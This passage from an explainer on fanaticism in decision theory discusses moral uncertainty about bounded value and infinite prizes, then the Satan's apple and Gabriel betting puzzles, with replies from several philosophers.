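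A defender of fanaticism can limit the principle to gambles that are independent of what happens elsewhere. Kosonen reports that Wilkinson does this in later work, and that the restricted principle still leads to fanaticism without the contradiction. The argument behind the Indology Objection is harder to defend, because it relies on a principle that fanatics violate when they keep swapping St Petersburg tickets. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

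### Doubting the floor

An agent may also be unsure whether it should have a floor at all. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that such an agent should mostly behave like a fanatic. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that value is bounded and can choose one of three prizes:

- Prize A is 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- Prize B is 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
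- Prize C is a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

B seems better than A because it offers far more value at the same odds. C offers a benefit only if value is unbounded, and on that view any chance of an infinite amount outweighs a finite one. C is therefore better than B, and so better than A. The same reasoning applies to threats, as in Pascal's Revenge. If the two views share a scale, even a 1% credence that suffering adds up without limit makes the expected loss infinite, so the floor no longer protects the agent. Beckstead and Thomas similarly conclude that agents that use expected utility to handle uncertainty about values must be reckless if they have any credence in recklessness.

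One reply is that the two views have no common scale. In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor argues that people can't count value like apples, and that even if they could, a unit on one view need not equal a unit on the other. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument needs only a ranking. If 10 trillion lives on the unbounded view matter more than 10,000 on the bounded view, and a tiny chance of infinitely many lives matters more than the 10 trillion, then by transitivity that chance also matters more than the 10,000. But anyone who doubts that the two views share a scale can also doubt the first comparison. The agent could treat the whole range of the bounded scale as more important than any finite amount on the unbounded one.

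The argument is also less convincing when the agent thinks fanaticism very unlikely. Bentham's Bulldog first shows that an agent with a 25% credence in fanaticism should prefer a minute chance of an infinite prize to several prizes that are more ordinary. He then considers an agent with a credence of only one in 10 billion and introduces a prize with better odds. He argues that this prize is better than the first infinite prize, and so better than all the others. But no agent has both credences, and the ranking of the first infinite prize depended on the 25% credence. To extend the argument to the more doubtful agent, he has to assume that a very small credence in enormous stakes should determine what the agent prefers, which is what people who ignore small probabilities deny.

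An agent might reply that its floor describes what it cares about, which leaves no room for uncertainty. Bentham's Bulldog responds that the agent could be wrong about what it cares about most deeply, or wrong to think that values depend only on its preferences. Even if it is uncertain, the agent could act only on the theory of value it finds most probable. It would then refuse the stranger if it were 99% sure of its floor. But if two theories were almost equally probable, a trivial piece of evidence could reverse all its decisions about enormous harms.

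### Satan's apple

Even an agent that is certain of its bounds can make a series of sensible choices that leaves it much worse off. In a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden for greed. Suppose the first piece is worth half a unit to her, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and that she loses 1,000 units if she is expelled. Her utility is then bounded between −1,000 and 1.

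Satan suggests that she consider one piece at a time. Taking the first piece makes her half a unit better off whatever she does with the others, because adding one piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. Taking any other piece also makes her better off, for the same reason. If she follows this advice, she takes them all and ends up at −999, when she could have had 0 by taking none. Nothing in the story is uncertain, so ignoring small probabilities would not have helped her either.

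Another of their puzzles is a problem for agents that use infinitesimal credences, which were one way to dismiss an infinite threat. God has chosen one planet from an infinite collection, and the archangel Gabriel gives each planet the same infinitesimal chance of being the one. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. On the first, Gabriel receives 50 cents unless God chose it, in which case he pays $2. On the second he receives 25 cents on the same terms, on the third 12.5 cents, and so on. Each bet looks favourable, because it offers a near-certain gain against an infinitesimal chance of losing $2. But if he takes them all, he is sure to lose one, and his winnings from the others come to less than $1, so he loses more than $1 overall. The problem arises because Gabriel spreads all his credence evenly over infinitely many possibilities, so a single infinitesimal credence in a mugger's story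 doesn't create it.

Arntzenius and colleagues defend Eve as they defended the agent with two tickets, since she could avoid ruin by binding herself to taking a large finite number of pieces. Meacham (2010) argues against this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He shows that if we excuse a decision rule whenever it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves, surprising consequences follow for other debates in decision theory. He suggests rejecting the excuse.

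Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, find the case puzzling because Eve relies on dominance, a model of rational thinking, and yet is open to a money pump. This makes her much like someone with circular preferences, even though her own preferences have no obvious defect. They trace the trouble to a jump at infinity: her utility rises towards 1 as she takes more pieces, but taking all of them gives her −999. Satan therefore has to make infinitely many offers to ruin her, and if he stops after a trillion pieces, she keeps both the fruit and the garden.
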